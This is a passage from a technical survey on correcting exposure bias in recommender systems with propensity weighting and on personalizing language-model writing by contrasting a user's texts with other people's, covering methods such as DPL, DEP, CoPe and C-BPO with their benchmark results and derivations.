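Since clicks occur with probability $\theta\gamma$, the average value of $Y/\theta$ is $\gamma$. The whole expression therefore averages to the loss we would compute if we knew what everyone liked.

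The second term is negative for every click unless exposure was certain. Film A shows why. Of 100 people, 80 would like it, but only 4 saw it and clicked. The other 96 are counted as dislikes, although 76 of them would like the film. With a propensity of 5%, each click counts as 20 likes and −19 dislikes. The 4 clicks therefore add 80 likes and remove 76 of the 96 dislikes, leaving the correct totals of 80 likes and 20 dislikes.

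So much depends on so few clicks that luck matters a great deal. If two people click instead of four, the estimate is 40%, and if six do, it is 120%. Saito and colleagues prove that each pair contributes a variance of

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\theta} - \gamma\right)\left(\delta^{(1)} - \delta^{(0)}\right)^2$$

For film A, this is 96 times what it would be if everyone had seen the film, so the service would need records from 96 times as many people to get an equally precise estimate.

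Their remedy is clipping, which raises every propensity below some floor $M$ to that floor. With a floor of 10%, each click on film A counts ten times instead of twenty. Two clicks then give 20% and six give 60%, so the estimate varies half as much, but around 40% instead of the true 80%. The order of the films is still right, since film B stays at 10%. A floor above 40% puts film B first again, and a floor of 100% removes the correction entirely. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that ordinary training in effect assumes everyone saw everything. As the floor rises, clipping first weakens the correction for the least exposed items, which need the largest correction.

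In a test on the random Yahoo! songs, the clipped estimator beat ExpoMF by 20.4% on DCG, a score that rewards putting liked songs near the top of a list of five. It also did better on the less popular half of the songs, except when only the first recommendation counted.

Saito and colleagues suspect that their propensities explain the exception. They had no exposure data, so they set each song's propensity to the square root of its clicks divided by the most popular song's clicks. A song with a hundredth of the top song's clicks gets a propensity of 10% for every listener. Such formulas are still common, and *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) calls the choice of propensities a major challenge. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) also starts from propensity weighting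 and tries to model the propensities better.

Substituting popularity for exposure is as risky here as in the Taobao method. In the running example, the true propensity is 100% for every kind of answer. The square-root formula, applied to the other users' picks, gives 100% for plain answers, 25% for joking ones and 43% for rambling ones. Dividing the target user's picks by these numbers puts jokes ahead of plain answers by two to one, because it works like the density ratio but divides by the square root of the other users' pick rates.

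### The pairwise version and its critics

BPR, which trains on pairs of recorded and missing items, has a corrected version too. Unbiased BPR multiplies the loss for a clicked item $i$ and any other item $j$ by

$$\frac{Y_i}{\theta_i}\left(1 - \frac{Y_j}{\theta_j}\right)$$

In the film example, people who would like A but not B outnumber those who would like B but not A by 36 to 1. Ordinary BPR learned a 2.4 to 1 preference for B. With the true propensities, the corrected version recovers the 36 to 1 ratio on average.

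Ren, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, object that the method's variance depends on two small propensities multiplied together. Two items with 5% exposure can give a single pair a weight of nearly 400, and the weight is negative when the user clicked on both. In practice, developers limit the negative terms. Ren and colleagues tried many limits and found that the best one always removed almost all of these terms, so the working version of the method is biased. In the film example, removing them entirely would leave a preference for A of 7.6 to 1, which is in the right direction but much too weak.

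Their alternative, UPL, uses only pairs of a clicked and an unclicked item. It weights each pair by $1/\theta_i$ and by the chance that the user dislikes the unclicked item, given that they didn't click on it. That chance is 21% for film A and 99% for film B, and these weights restore the 36 to 1 ratio without any negative terms. But the chance of dislike depends on $\gamma$, which the system is trying to learn. Ren and colleagues take $\gamma$ from a model trained with Saito and colleagues' estimator, and use the same square-root propensities.

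They compared the methods on randomly chosen songs and coats, again with DCG for the top five:

| Method | Yahoo! songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorization | 0.096 | 0.124 |
| Saito and colleagues' estimator | 0.099 | 0.125 |
| Ordinary BPR | 0.104 | 0.121 |
| Unbiased BPR, negative terms kept | 0.104 | 0.126 |
| Unbiased BPR, negative terms limited | 0.107 | 0.127 |
| UPL | 0.110 | 0.129 |

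UPL beats ordinary BPR by about 6% on both datasets. But the single-item estimator improves on weighted matrix factorization by only 3% on songs and less than 1% on coats, far less than the original paper's lead over ExpoMF would suggest. The two papers converted star ratings into clicks differently, which may explain part of the difference. Ordinary BPR, which has no exposure correction, also beat the single-item estimator on songs. Correcting for exposure seems to help, but other design choices can matter as much.

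### When exposure and liking go together

So far we have assumed that exposure and liking are independent. Suppose instead that half of a film's possible audience are fans of its director. Fans have a 90% chance of hearing about the film and an 80% chance of liking it. For everyone else the chances are 10% and 20%. Average exposure is then 50%, and 37% of people watch the film. Dividing 37% by 50% gives an estimate that 74% of people would like the film, although only 50% would. The estimate is too high, even with the correct average exposure, because the people who would like the film were more likely to hear about it.

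Statisticians call this confounding. If the service knows who the fans are, it can make the correction separately for each group and get the right answer. Xu and colleagues point out that the product formula needs data on every factor that affects both exposure and liking, which are rarely available.

A popular refinement, the doubly robust estimator, doesn't solve the problem. It predicts the model's error $\hat e$ on every item and uses the recorded errors $e$ to correct those predictions:

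$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \left[\hat e_{ui} + \frac{O_{ui}\,(e_{ui} - \hat e_{ui})}{\hat P_{ui}}\right]$$

Here $O$ is 1 if the rating is in the record and 0 otherwise, and $\hat P$ is the estimated propensity. The estimator is unbiased if either the predicted errors or the propensities are right. But *PUID* (Li, 2026) cites a proof that hidden confounding biases both this estimator and ordinary weighting, even when the propensities are exactly right given everything the system has recorded.

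One response is to assume that the true weight lies within some range of the estimated one, and to train the model to do well under the least favourable weights in that range. In the fan example, the estimated weight is 2 for everyone, while the true weights are 1.1 for fans and 10 for the rest, so the range would have to be very wide. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that these methods work only if the true propensities lie within the assumed limits. Li sets a separate range for each pair of user and item, and makes it narrower where recorded features predict exposure well. Li reports better results than earlier methods on three datasets, but the approach assumes that hidden causes have little effect where prediction is good.

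*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about companies that run their own recommender. The system chose its past recommendations using data the company has, so in principle the company can adjust for all of them. This is a good reason to keep those data, but the adjustment covers exposure through the recommender, not through a friend's suggestion or an advertisement elsewhere.

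In *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback*, a summary of Islam's doctoral research, Islam (2026) writes that propensity methods are sensitive to wrong propensities, have high variance and often need randomization. For ranked lists, Islam proposes a method that doesn't use propensities. It predicts where the old system would have placed each item and gives the click model the difference between the predicted and actual positions as an extra input. The method still needs a good model of how the old system ranked items.

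### What exposure would mean for a text

To use these corrections in a writing assistant, a developer would need a propensity for each presumed negative. For a stranger's email, the chance that the target user could have written it is more relevant than the chance that they would have come across it, as with a film, because the user was deciding what to write. To write it, they would have needed the vocabulary, the facts and the idea.

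For the exact text of another person's email, both chances are practically zero, so ExpoMF would give the email no weight as a negative, and the contrast would have no negatives left. Saito and colleagues' estimator would not help either. It counts an item the user didn't click as a full dislike, whatever the propensity, and relies on clicks by similar people to correct the error. For Film A, four people in every hundred supply those clicks, but for a stranger's email only its author does.

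It makes more sense to estimate propensities for habits, such as opening with a greeting or ending with a joke. Nearly everyone has seen greetings and can write one, so a user who never does has probably decided against it, but a user who never opens with a line of poetry may not have thought of it. A habit's popularity among other users would be a fair guide to exposure, as long as the developer used it only to weigh habits the target user lacks. Dividing the user's own habits by their popularity would bring back the density ratio.

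Confounding is also likely. People read what they enjoy and learn to write from what they read, so they are probably better at writing the kinds of text they like.

The nearest thing to such an estimate is a version of ExpoMF that Liang and colleagues built for research papers. It uses the bookmarks of 45,293 people to learn which topics each reader tends to come across. If a computer scientist hasn't bookmarked a computer science paper, the model treats this as stronger evidence of a lack of interest than a missing bookmark for a biology paper. The share of hidden bookmarks that ranked in the top 20 rose from 13.9% to 14.4%. But the model estimates what people read, which can include papers they could never have written.

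An assistant that shows its user two drafts has a record of what it showed, so it doesn't have to estimate exposure. If it also chooses one of the drafts at random from a fixed set, each draft's chance of appearing is known. Schnabel and colleagues' method, which weights the user's choices using these chances (propensities), works best in cases like this, where the system sets them itself.

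## Does telling a language model how a user differs help it write for them?

Developers who use other people's texts as a baseline, rather than as negative examples, can avoid estimating what a person could have written. In published tests, telling a language model how the user differs from others makes its drafts slightly more similar to what the user wrote, but most of the improvement comes from the user's own past texts.

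### How the tests score a draft

Many of these tests come from two collections of personal writing tasks. LaMP covers short texts, such as news headlines, research paper titles and reworded tweets, and LongLaMP covers longer ones, such as abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. For example, a model might get a news article without its headline, along with other headlines by the same editor. Its score depends on how closely its draft matches the editor's actual headline. Other studies use Amazon reviews in the same way.

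The usual scores measure how many words two texts share. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, while ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, and lowers the score when the matching words are in a different order. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a reviewer wrote "The plot drags but I loved the ending". The draft "The story is slow though I adored how it finished" expresses the same opinion but scores only 0.22 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. "I loved the plot but the ending drags" rearranges the reviewer's words into the opposite opinion, and it scores 1 on ROUGE-1 and 0.63 on ROUGE-L. Averages over thousands of texts are more meaningful, because a model that captures a person's habits will usually use more of that person's words. But small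 differences in these scores are weak evidence of how good the drafts are.

### Showing the model other people's texts

The simplest method puts good and bad examples in the prompt. Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, gave a model pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and a cooking forum. The good answer had the most votes and the bad one had the fewest. The model had to analyze what separated the good answers from the bad ones before writing a new answer. With ChatGPT on the Reddit questions, this beat a prompt without examples in 76% of cases, compared with 64% for a prompt with only two good examples.

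The bad answers in this experiment were better negative examples than a stranger's email, because readers had seen them and could vote on them. But as Gao and Das point out, votes measure popularity, which may not match any one person's preference. They got results about as good, and sometimes better, when the model wrote the bad answers itself. Perhaps the model mainly needs an example of its own default style to move away from.

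Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2025), in *Improving RAG for Personalization with Author Features and Contrastive Examples*, applied this idea to personal writing. Their prompts contained the target author's past texts and a few texts by the least similar authors. Adding the other authors' texts raised ROUGE-L by at least 1% on each of three LaMP tasks. The largest overall gain, 15% in ROUGE-1 on tweets, came from prompts that also listed the target author's most frequent words and grammatical patterns, so the contrast accounts for only part of it.

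For research paper titles, the contrast with other authors helped more than any other single addition to the prompt. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to the vast differences between academic fields. If they are right, the model may have learned mostly what each author writes about, such as batteries or proteins, and little about how they like to phrase a title.

Their prompts sometimes described the author with numbers, such as the average positivity of the author's writing. These numbers helped less than descriptions in words, and some made the results worse. The models tended to exaggerate them and write texts that were much too positive or too negative. A language model can therefore exaggerate a user's traits even when the description of them is accurate.

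### Describing the differences in words

*Measuring What Makes You Unique* presents DPL, a method that has a language model state explicitly how a user differs from other people. To write a new review for a user, DPL retrieves eight of their past reviews that seem relevant. For each one, it finds everyone else who reviewed the same item and sorts all the reviewers, including the user, into five groups by how similar their texts are. It then takes the most central person from each of the four groups that don't include the user.

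The model compares the user's review with those four. It has to describe how they differ in writing style (such as vocabulary and sentence structure), emotional style, and semantic style (how densely and logically the person presents ideas). It then summarizes these differences together with the user's own reviews, and the summary guides the new draft.

Comparing reviews of the same item removes much of the confounding by topic. If two people review the same cookbook, their reviews can't differ because only one of them was writing about food. Other causes remain. For example, the user may sound angry because they hated that particular book, though comparing eight different items should average out some of this. People who review the same book also tend to share some tastes, so they are a closer comparison group than random users. The earlier calculation showed that a closer group makes the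 contrast milder. This kind of comparison usually isn't possible for private emails, because nobody else has answered the same message.

On Amazon book reviews, DPL and its competitors scored as follows. All of them used the same language model, with 14 billion parameters.

| Method | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.2711 |
| User's past reviews | 0.3238 |
| Summary of the user's past reviews | 0.3183 |
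| Summary that also draws on another user's review, adapted from Gao and Das | 0.3262 |
| User's past reviews and a review by a similar user | 0.3271 |
| DPL | 0.3318 |
| DPL with random comparison users | 0.3299 |
| DPL with the least similar comparison users | 0.3299 |
| DPL without the three dimensions | 0.3235 |
| DPL with writing style only | 0.3303 |

The user's own reviews account for most of the improvement. Adding them to the prompt raised the score by 0.053, and DPL added another 0.008. DPL's lead over the best competitor is 0.0047, about as much as its score varied when the researchers changed how randomly the model picks words. The lead is probably still real, because DPL came first on all six measures for books, for films and for CDs. On CDs it beat the best competitor by an average of 4.3%.

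Choosing the comparison users carefully made little difference. Comparing the user with random reviewers of the same item gave almost the same score, well within the variation. So did comparing the user with the least similar reviewers, even though that should make the differences most obvious.

The three dimensions seem to matter more. Without them, the model could describe any differences, and it did no better on ROUGE-1 than with the user's past reviews alone. Using writing style alone recovered most of the loss and scored slightly higher on METEOR than the full method. None of these variants kept the three dimensions while removing the other users, so some of DPL's gain may come from directing the model to useful features of the user's writing, which it could describe without comparing the user with anyone else.

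In DRP, the method by Chen and colleagues, the model defines each dimension itself, describes how the user differs on it, and then checks the list for differences that don't hold up. For example, it identified that one book reviewer tended to mention related experiences, such as podcasts about true crime, while others kept to a brief summary. As defined, the method doesn't require the past reviews it compares to be about the same item, so differences in topic could be mistaken for differences between people.

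DRP scored 0.339 on books when the model it used to find the differences was the same size as DPL's, compared with 0.329 for DPL in the same experiment. It reached 0.342 with a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, but fell slightly below DPL with the smallest models. Reasoning didn't reliably help. On books, the reasoning models did worse than ordinary models at the two smaller sizes and better at the largest.

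DRP's success is a little surprising, because DPL's results suggested that an open-ended comparison isn't very useful. One likely reason is that DRP makes the model define its own dimensions before using them, rather than just dropping the dimensions. Chen and colleagues also found that models that identified more distinct, valid differences led to better drafts. But larger models may be better at describing a writer in general, and the experiments didn't have them describe the user's own reviews without a comparison.

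### Subtracting other people's reviews

A written list of differences can miss habits that are hard to put into words. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, therefore compare texts as embeddings, or lists of numbers. Their method, DEP, takes the embedding $e_i$ of the user's review of item $i$ and subtracts the average embedding of the $m$ other reviews of that item:

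$$d_i = e_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e_{ij}$$

A small network compresses both $e_i$ and $d_i$ to keep only the most informative features. A second network converts the results into a form that the language model can process like words in the prompt. Training adjusts these two networks and leaves the language model unchanged.

Qiu and colleagues tested what each embedding contributes, with and without the text of the user's past reviews in the prompt. The scores are for METEOR.

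| What the model received | Books | Films and TV | CDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.1735 | 0.1503 | 0.1561 |
| Own-history embedding | 0.1718 | 0.1625 | 0.1711 |
| Difference embedding | 0.1839 | 0.1546 | 0.1616 |
| Both embeddings | 0.2227 | 0.1871 | 0.1853 |
| Past reviews and own-history embedding | 0.3110 | 0.2332 | 0.2268 |
| Past reviews and difference embedding | 0.2781 | 0.2128 | 0.2108 |
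| Past reviews and both embeddings | 0.3156 | 0.2381 | 0.2364 |

The difference works much better when added to the user's own history than when replacing it. When the prompt included past reviews, the difference embedding did worse than the own-history embedding on all three datasets. Adding it to the own-history embedding improved the score by 1.5% on books, 2.1% on films and 4.2% on CDs. Adding it helped far more when the prompt left out past reviews, improving the score on books by 30%.

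These gains may come from information about the other reviews rather than from the subtraction itself. Subtracting $d_i$ from $e_i$ gives back the average of the other reviews, so a model with both embeddings can learn roughly what people usually write about an item as well as how this user departs from it. Similarly, the density ratio in the running example gave the right ranking only when combined with other users' habits. An experiment that gave the model the user's embedding and the average, but not their difference, would show whether the subtraction matters.

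Overall, DEP did much better than DPL. On books, DEP scored 0.316 on METEOR with a 7-billion-parameter model, while DPL scored 0.246 with the same model and 0.300 with a much larger one. But DEP trains its two small networks on other reviews from the same site, whereas DPL only uses prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that embeddings capture differences better than words do.

### Contrasting two models

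CoPe, the method by Bu and colleagues that steers a model as it writes, uses one model trained on other users' texts for the same task and a copy of it that has had further training on the target user's texts. At each step, it picks the word $w$ with the highest score

$$\log \pi_{\text{user}}(w) - a \log \pi_{\text{others}}(w)$$

where $\pi_{\text{user}}$ and $\pi_{\text{others}}$ are the two models' probabilities for the word. This has the same form as the milder contrast in the running example, with single words in place of whole answers. To avoid picking words that are distinctive but absurd, CoPe considers only words that the personal model finds at least a tenth as likely as its favourite.

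Bu and colleagues set the weight $a$ to 0.3 for LaMP and 0.1 for LongLaMP. Both weights are low, but 0.3 is above the running example's tipping point of 0.25. On headlines, scores peaked at about 0.3 and fell slightly at higher weights.

CoPe also uses a contrast in training, where DPO treats the user's real text as the preferred answer. For the rejected answer, the model trained on other users writes three drafts, and CoPe keeps the one that looks least like the target user's work, judged by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. This protects other people's privacy, because their texts are never used directly as rejected answers. But the drafts still reflect other people's habits, so they can contain things the target user would like.

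The fairest comparison is with a model trained in the ordinary way on the same user's texts. The scores are ROUGE-L, averaged over the 100 users with the longest histories.

| Task | Trained on other users | Then trained on the user | CoPe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.239 |
| Product reviews | 0.122 | 0.134 | 0.146 |
| Reddit posts | 0.107 | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| Headlines | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.184 |
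| Titles of papers | 0.456 | 0.454 | 0.461 |

CoPe improves on ordinary personal training by 7–10% for the longer texts and by 1–2% for headlines and titles. On abstracts, the score rose from 0.218 to 0.232 with only the contrast during writing, to 0.230 with only the DPO training, and to 0.239 with both. This is better evidence than the prompting studies offer, because the personal model learned from the same user's texts whether or not the contrast was used.

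The contrast may not have to be with other people. In a test on headlines, Bu and colleagues replaced the model trained on other users with the user's own model from before the DPO stage. This worked about as well, while a contrast with the original, untuned language model worked worst. The scores differed only slightly, so a similar test on longer texts would be more informative. But the result suggests that some of CoPe's gain may come from amplifying whatever the model learned in the last stage of training.

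### Why unusual users gain more

*Measuring What Makes You Unique* also reports that DPL improves scores over no personalization by more for "unique" users than for the rest. It represents each user by the embeddings of their past reviews and defines unique users as the half farthest from the average. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern for both DPL and DEP on CDs.

We would expect any method that works to help more when the user is further from average. A model that knows nothing about a user writes roughly like the average person, so its drafts are already nearly right for someone close to the average. If 5% of people's answers are jokes and one user jokes 6% of the time, perfect knowledge of that user would hardly change the drafts. The drafts would need much more correction for a user who jokes 30% of the time, but the system could learn how often that user jokes from their texts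 alone.

The result therefore doesn't show that comparing people is what helps unusual users. Showing that would require testing DPL against a method that uses only the person's own past texts, and checking whether DPL's lead is larger for the unusual half of users.

### Sounding like the user and pleasing the user

So far, the tests have given higher scores to text that resembles what the user actually wrote. CoPe's headline for an article about a photographer scored higher because it ended in "(PHOTOS)", as the editor's real headline did. We don't know whether the editor likes that ending or would prefer to drop it. Similarly, short drafts would score badly for someone who writes rambling emails but wants short ones.

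Measuring imitation is still useful because many people want a writing assistant to sound like them. Scoring drafts by their overlap with a user's real texts also penalizes some kinds of exaggeration. If a user jokes in 30% of their emails and the assistant jokes in all of them, most of its drafts will match poorly. Gains in ROUGE and METEOR are therefore reasonable evidence that telling a model how a user differs from others helps it predict what they would write, but they don't show whether the user would prefer the resulting drafts.

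Some of these studies also have a language model grade the drafts, but this doesn't remove the problem. DPL's graders compare each draft with the user's real review, so they also reward imitation, though more flexibly than word counts do. On books, DPL practically tied with the best competitors according to one of the two graders, scoring 0.6300 to their 0.6292.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 participants choose writing tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. The participants wrote some texts alone and produced others by editing a language model's draft, then rated how well each text captured their style. The researchers also measured style with a model trained to place texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors far apart.

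The ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the measurements for the drafts and their edited versions. By the model's measure, the edited texts were still closer to machine writing than to the person's own unaided writing, but participants felt the edited texts represented them just as well as what they had written alone. Their edits were often small and personal, such as changing "cozy" to "comfortable". Some removed flowery phrases, and others added clichés.

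This is relevant to contrastive personalization because the style model learned by contrasting authors. It measures what identifies a writer, which was only a weak guide to what the writers recognized as their own style. The writers may have overlooked real differences, or the differences may not have mattered to them. The measurements were also imperfect because Baumler and colleagues had to compare texts from different tasks, such as vows with an apology.

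Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found a similar gap. Thirty people rated summaries for an assigned audience, either children or busy managers, and then edited them. Their ratings correlated at 0.37 with how close each original summary was in meaning to their edited version. They were judging what suited the audience, so the study is weak evidence of their own taste.

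The researchers also ran the experiment with a language model playing the participants. For the children's summaries, its edited versions were nearly twice as long as the human ones. In the simulation, both personalization methods soon outperformed a system that learned nothing about the user. Among real people, only one improved over time, and the people using it had mostly just cut sentences. These differences are a good reason to be careful with evaluations that use a language model in place of real users. Neither study compared drafts written with and without information about other people.

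*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognize what a particular person wants, without using that person's writing as the standard. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of what that user needs from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer to meet these criteria and another to avoid them. Human annotators, who were not the users, gave the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 on the criteria and the second kind about 1.5. They rated both kinds highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the second kind scored slightly lower.

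The two answers to a question shared many words, with a ROUGE-1 score of about 0.4, compared with 0.33 between DPL's drafts and the users' real reviews. The tasks are too different to compare the scores directly, but the result shows that an answer can miss nearly everything a user asked for and still share many words with one that satisfies them.

The benchmark then tests whether reward models, which score answers, can pick the better one. Models given the user's criteria were right 98–99% of the time. Without any information about the user, the best model was right 76% of the time on its best group of questions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

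Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made the general-purpose reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn those questions into a list of likely criteria worked better, and usually restored accuracy to the original level or above. This fits DPL's results, where the three dimensions mattered more than the choice of comparison users. A model seems to need a user's history interpreted for the task at hand, and that interpretation doesn't have to come from a contrast with other people.

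Ma, Gao and colleagues explain that many personal criteria, such as a clear structure and practical advice, match what most people want. A model that knows nothing about the user can therefore reach 76%, about halfway between guessing and near-perfect accuracy, although the slightly lower quality of the rejected answers may have helped. This supports the earlier point that a draft needs ordinary features as well as distinctive ones.

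## Can shared tastes be removed from the negative examples?

When other people's texts serve as negative examples, training also penalizes habits that the target user shares. Ma and colleagues try to prevent this with C-BPO, a method that subtracts an estimate of what those texts have in common with the target user's. C-BPO scores clearly better than the same training without the subtraction. But the mathematics suggests the subtraction doesn't remove shared tastes, so the improvement probably has other causes.

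### Learning without real negatives

The correction comes from positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier from known positives and a mixed set whose labels are unknown. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) had 2,453 known positives from a database of proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes, and 4,906 unlabeled records chosen at random from a general protein database. Treating all the random records as negatives would have mislabeled the 348 that belonged in the specialized database. Elkan and Noto knew this only because they had already checked by hand.

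Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the unlabeled examples are hidden positives, and that these resemble the known positives. If we treat every unlabeled example as a negative, the average loss $R_u^-$ is

$$R_u^- = \alpha R_p^- + (1-\alpha) R_n^-$$

Here $R_p^-$ is the average loss from treating a positive as a negative, and $R_n^-$ is the average loss on true negatives. The known positives give an estimate of $R_p^-$, so we can solve for the part we want:

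$$R_n^- = \frac{R_u^- - \alpha R_p^-}{1-\alpha}$$

If 10% of the unlabeled examples are hidden positives, and the average loss is 0.5 on the unlabeled examples and 2 on positives treated as negatives, then the hidden positives contribute 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 of the 0.5. The average loss on the true negatives is therefore (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.33. We can calculate this without knowing which examples are the true negatives.

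*Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) used the same subtraction to train models on unlabeled photos. The model learns to represent two altered copies of a photo similarly and random other photos differently. If the collection shows ten equally common kinds of object, one random photo in ten shows the same kind as the original, and the model shouldn't learn to represent that photo differently. Correcting for this raised accuracy from 73.6% to 74.6% on photos of 100 kinds of object, and improved results on four of six tests with sentences. The theory suits this problem well because the random photos do include hidden positives and, if all kinds are equally common, the number of kinds gives $\alpha$.

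Recommenders have the same problem with unchosen items. *Debiased Pairwise Learning from Positive-Unlabeled Implicit Feedback* (2023) describes a related method that estimates the chance that each unlabeled example is a true negative.

### How C-BPO works

C-BPO adds the subtraction to BCO's classifier, in which each text's score $s$ is its implicit reward minus a reference point. If $\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}$ are averages over the two sets of texts, C-BPO minimizes

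$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[-\log\sigma(s)] + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\Big\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[-\log\sigma(-s)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[-\log\sigma(-s)]\Big\}$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, this is the BCO loss. The new last term treats the user's own texts as negatives and subtracts a share of the resulting loss from the loss on other people's texts.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the maximum with zero, or clamp. The true loss on negatives can't be below zero, but the estimate can fall below zero if a flexible model memorizes its training data. Kiryo and colleagues trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones using 100 known even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. Without the clamp, the training loss fell below zero, and the network ended up doing worse on new digits than one trained on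 100 even and 50 odd digits. With the clamp, it did better than both. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on this estimator.

C-BPO also keeps separate moving averages of the implicit reward for the user's texts and for other people's, and uses the midpoint of the two averages as the reference point. A single average over each training batch would drift towards whichever set was larger.

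### Results on five writing tasks

Ma and colleagues tested C-BPO on five tasks from the LaMP and LongLaMP collections. The target users had long histories, with averages ranging from about 260 texts for Reddit posts to about 1,300 for abstracts. Personal training started from a model already tuned to the task on other people's data. The scores below are ROUGE-1 scores for a 7-billion-parameter model.

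| Task | Starting model | Fine-tuned on the user's texts | KTO | BCO | CoPe | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.357 | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.392 | 0.398 |
| Product reviews | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.253 | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| Headlines | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| Titles of papers | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.519 | 0.539 |

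KTO and BCO, trained with other people's texts as thumbs-down examples, did worse than plain fine-tuning on all five tasks. They did worse than the starting model on headlines and titles, but better than it on the three longer tasks.

C-BPO beat plain fine-tuning by 5–11% and had the best ROUGE-1 score on every task. It also had the best ROUGE-L score on every task except Reddit posts, where CoPe scored 0.120 and C-BPO scored 0.118. Tests with other language models gave similar results.

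Ma and colleagues tested two ratios of negative to positive texts, 1:1 and 1.5:1, on the 40 users with the longest histories. The extra negatives made the results worse when the system had less than half of the user's history, and helped only when it had more. Without the separate moving averages, the larger set of negatives could make C-BPO perform worse than plain fine-tuning.

### Do the negatives contain the user's own kind of text?

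Positive-unlabeled learning needs hidden positives in the unlabeled set. Elkan and Noto also assume that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. For a writing assistant, this would mean that a stranger's email that the user would like is as likely to be in the user's history as one the user wrote, but the stranger's email has no chance of being there.

Ma and colleagues accept that the two sets of texts are separate, but argue that each text mixes general features, such as knowledge of the task and widely shared tastes, with features specific to its author. Treating other people's texts as negatives pushes the model away from both kinds of feature. Subtracting the loss on the user's texts pushes it back towards the general features, and they say the two pushes on those features cancel.

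A simple calculation shows that this isn't what happens at the start of training, when every text has a score of zero. Suppose a share $a$ of the user's emails and a share $b$ of other people's emails open with a greeting. The user's emails push greetings up and the others push them down, so in BCO the total push is proportional to $a - b$. If greetings are equally common in both sets, the pushes already cancel without a correction. C-BPO changes the total to

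$$\frac{a-b}{1-\alpha}$$

If 90% of the user's emails and 95% of other people's open with a greeting, BCO pushes the model slightly away from greetings. C-BPO with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 pushes it away twice as strongly.

The balance changes as training separates the two sets. Suppose the user's texts now score 0.4 and the others −0.4, and every text has a greeting. In BCO, the upward and downward pushes on greetings are both 0.40. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, C-BPO has an upward push of 1 and a downward push of 0.80, so it now favors the shared habit. But the correction applies the extra upward push to everything in the user's texts, without identifying what they have in common with the others.

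### What the corrected score measures

We can also ask what C-BPO would learn with unlimited data and a model that could give each option any score. This calculation isn't in Ma and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their loss. Let $r$ be how often other users choose an option, divided by how often the target user does. This is the density ratio turned upside down. Ignoring the clamp for now, the loss on option $y$ is

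$$-p_t(y)\log\sigma(s) \;-\; \frac{p_o(y)-\alpha p_t(y)}{1-\alpha}\,\log\sigma(-s)$$

As in the earlier derivation, the best score is the log of the first weight divided by the second:

$$s(y) = -\log\frac{r-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, the score is the log of the density ratio. For any larger $\alpha$ that the formula allows, the score still falls as $r$ rises and is still zero when $r$ is 1. The correction therefore moves the other scores further from zero without changing the ranking or which options fall below zero.

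Elkan and Noto had pointed out the general version of this in 2008. Under their assumptions, a classifier that treats every unlabeled example as negative ranks examples in the same order as the corrected classifier, so someone who needs only a ranking can skip the correction.

In the running example, other users joke one-sixth as often as the target user, so $\alpha$ can't be more than 1/6. Any larger value would remove more jokes from the other users' picks than they contain.

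| | Plain | Joking | Rambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negatives with $\alpha$ = 0 | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Negatives with $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 82% | 2% | 16% |
| Negatives with $\alpha$ = 1/6 | 84% | 0% | 16% |
| Score with $\alpha$ = 0 | −0.29 | 1.79 | −0.41 |
| Score with $\alpha$ = 0.1 | −0.32 | 2.60 | −0.44 |
| Score with $\alpha$ = 1/6 | −0.34 | Infinite | −0.47 |

Even with the largest possible correction, 84% of the "purified" negatives are plain answers, which the target user likes best. The correction removes the jokes, the user's most distinctive taste, so the shared taste makes up a larger part of what remains.

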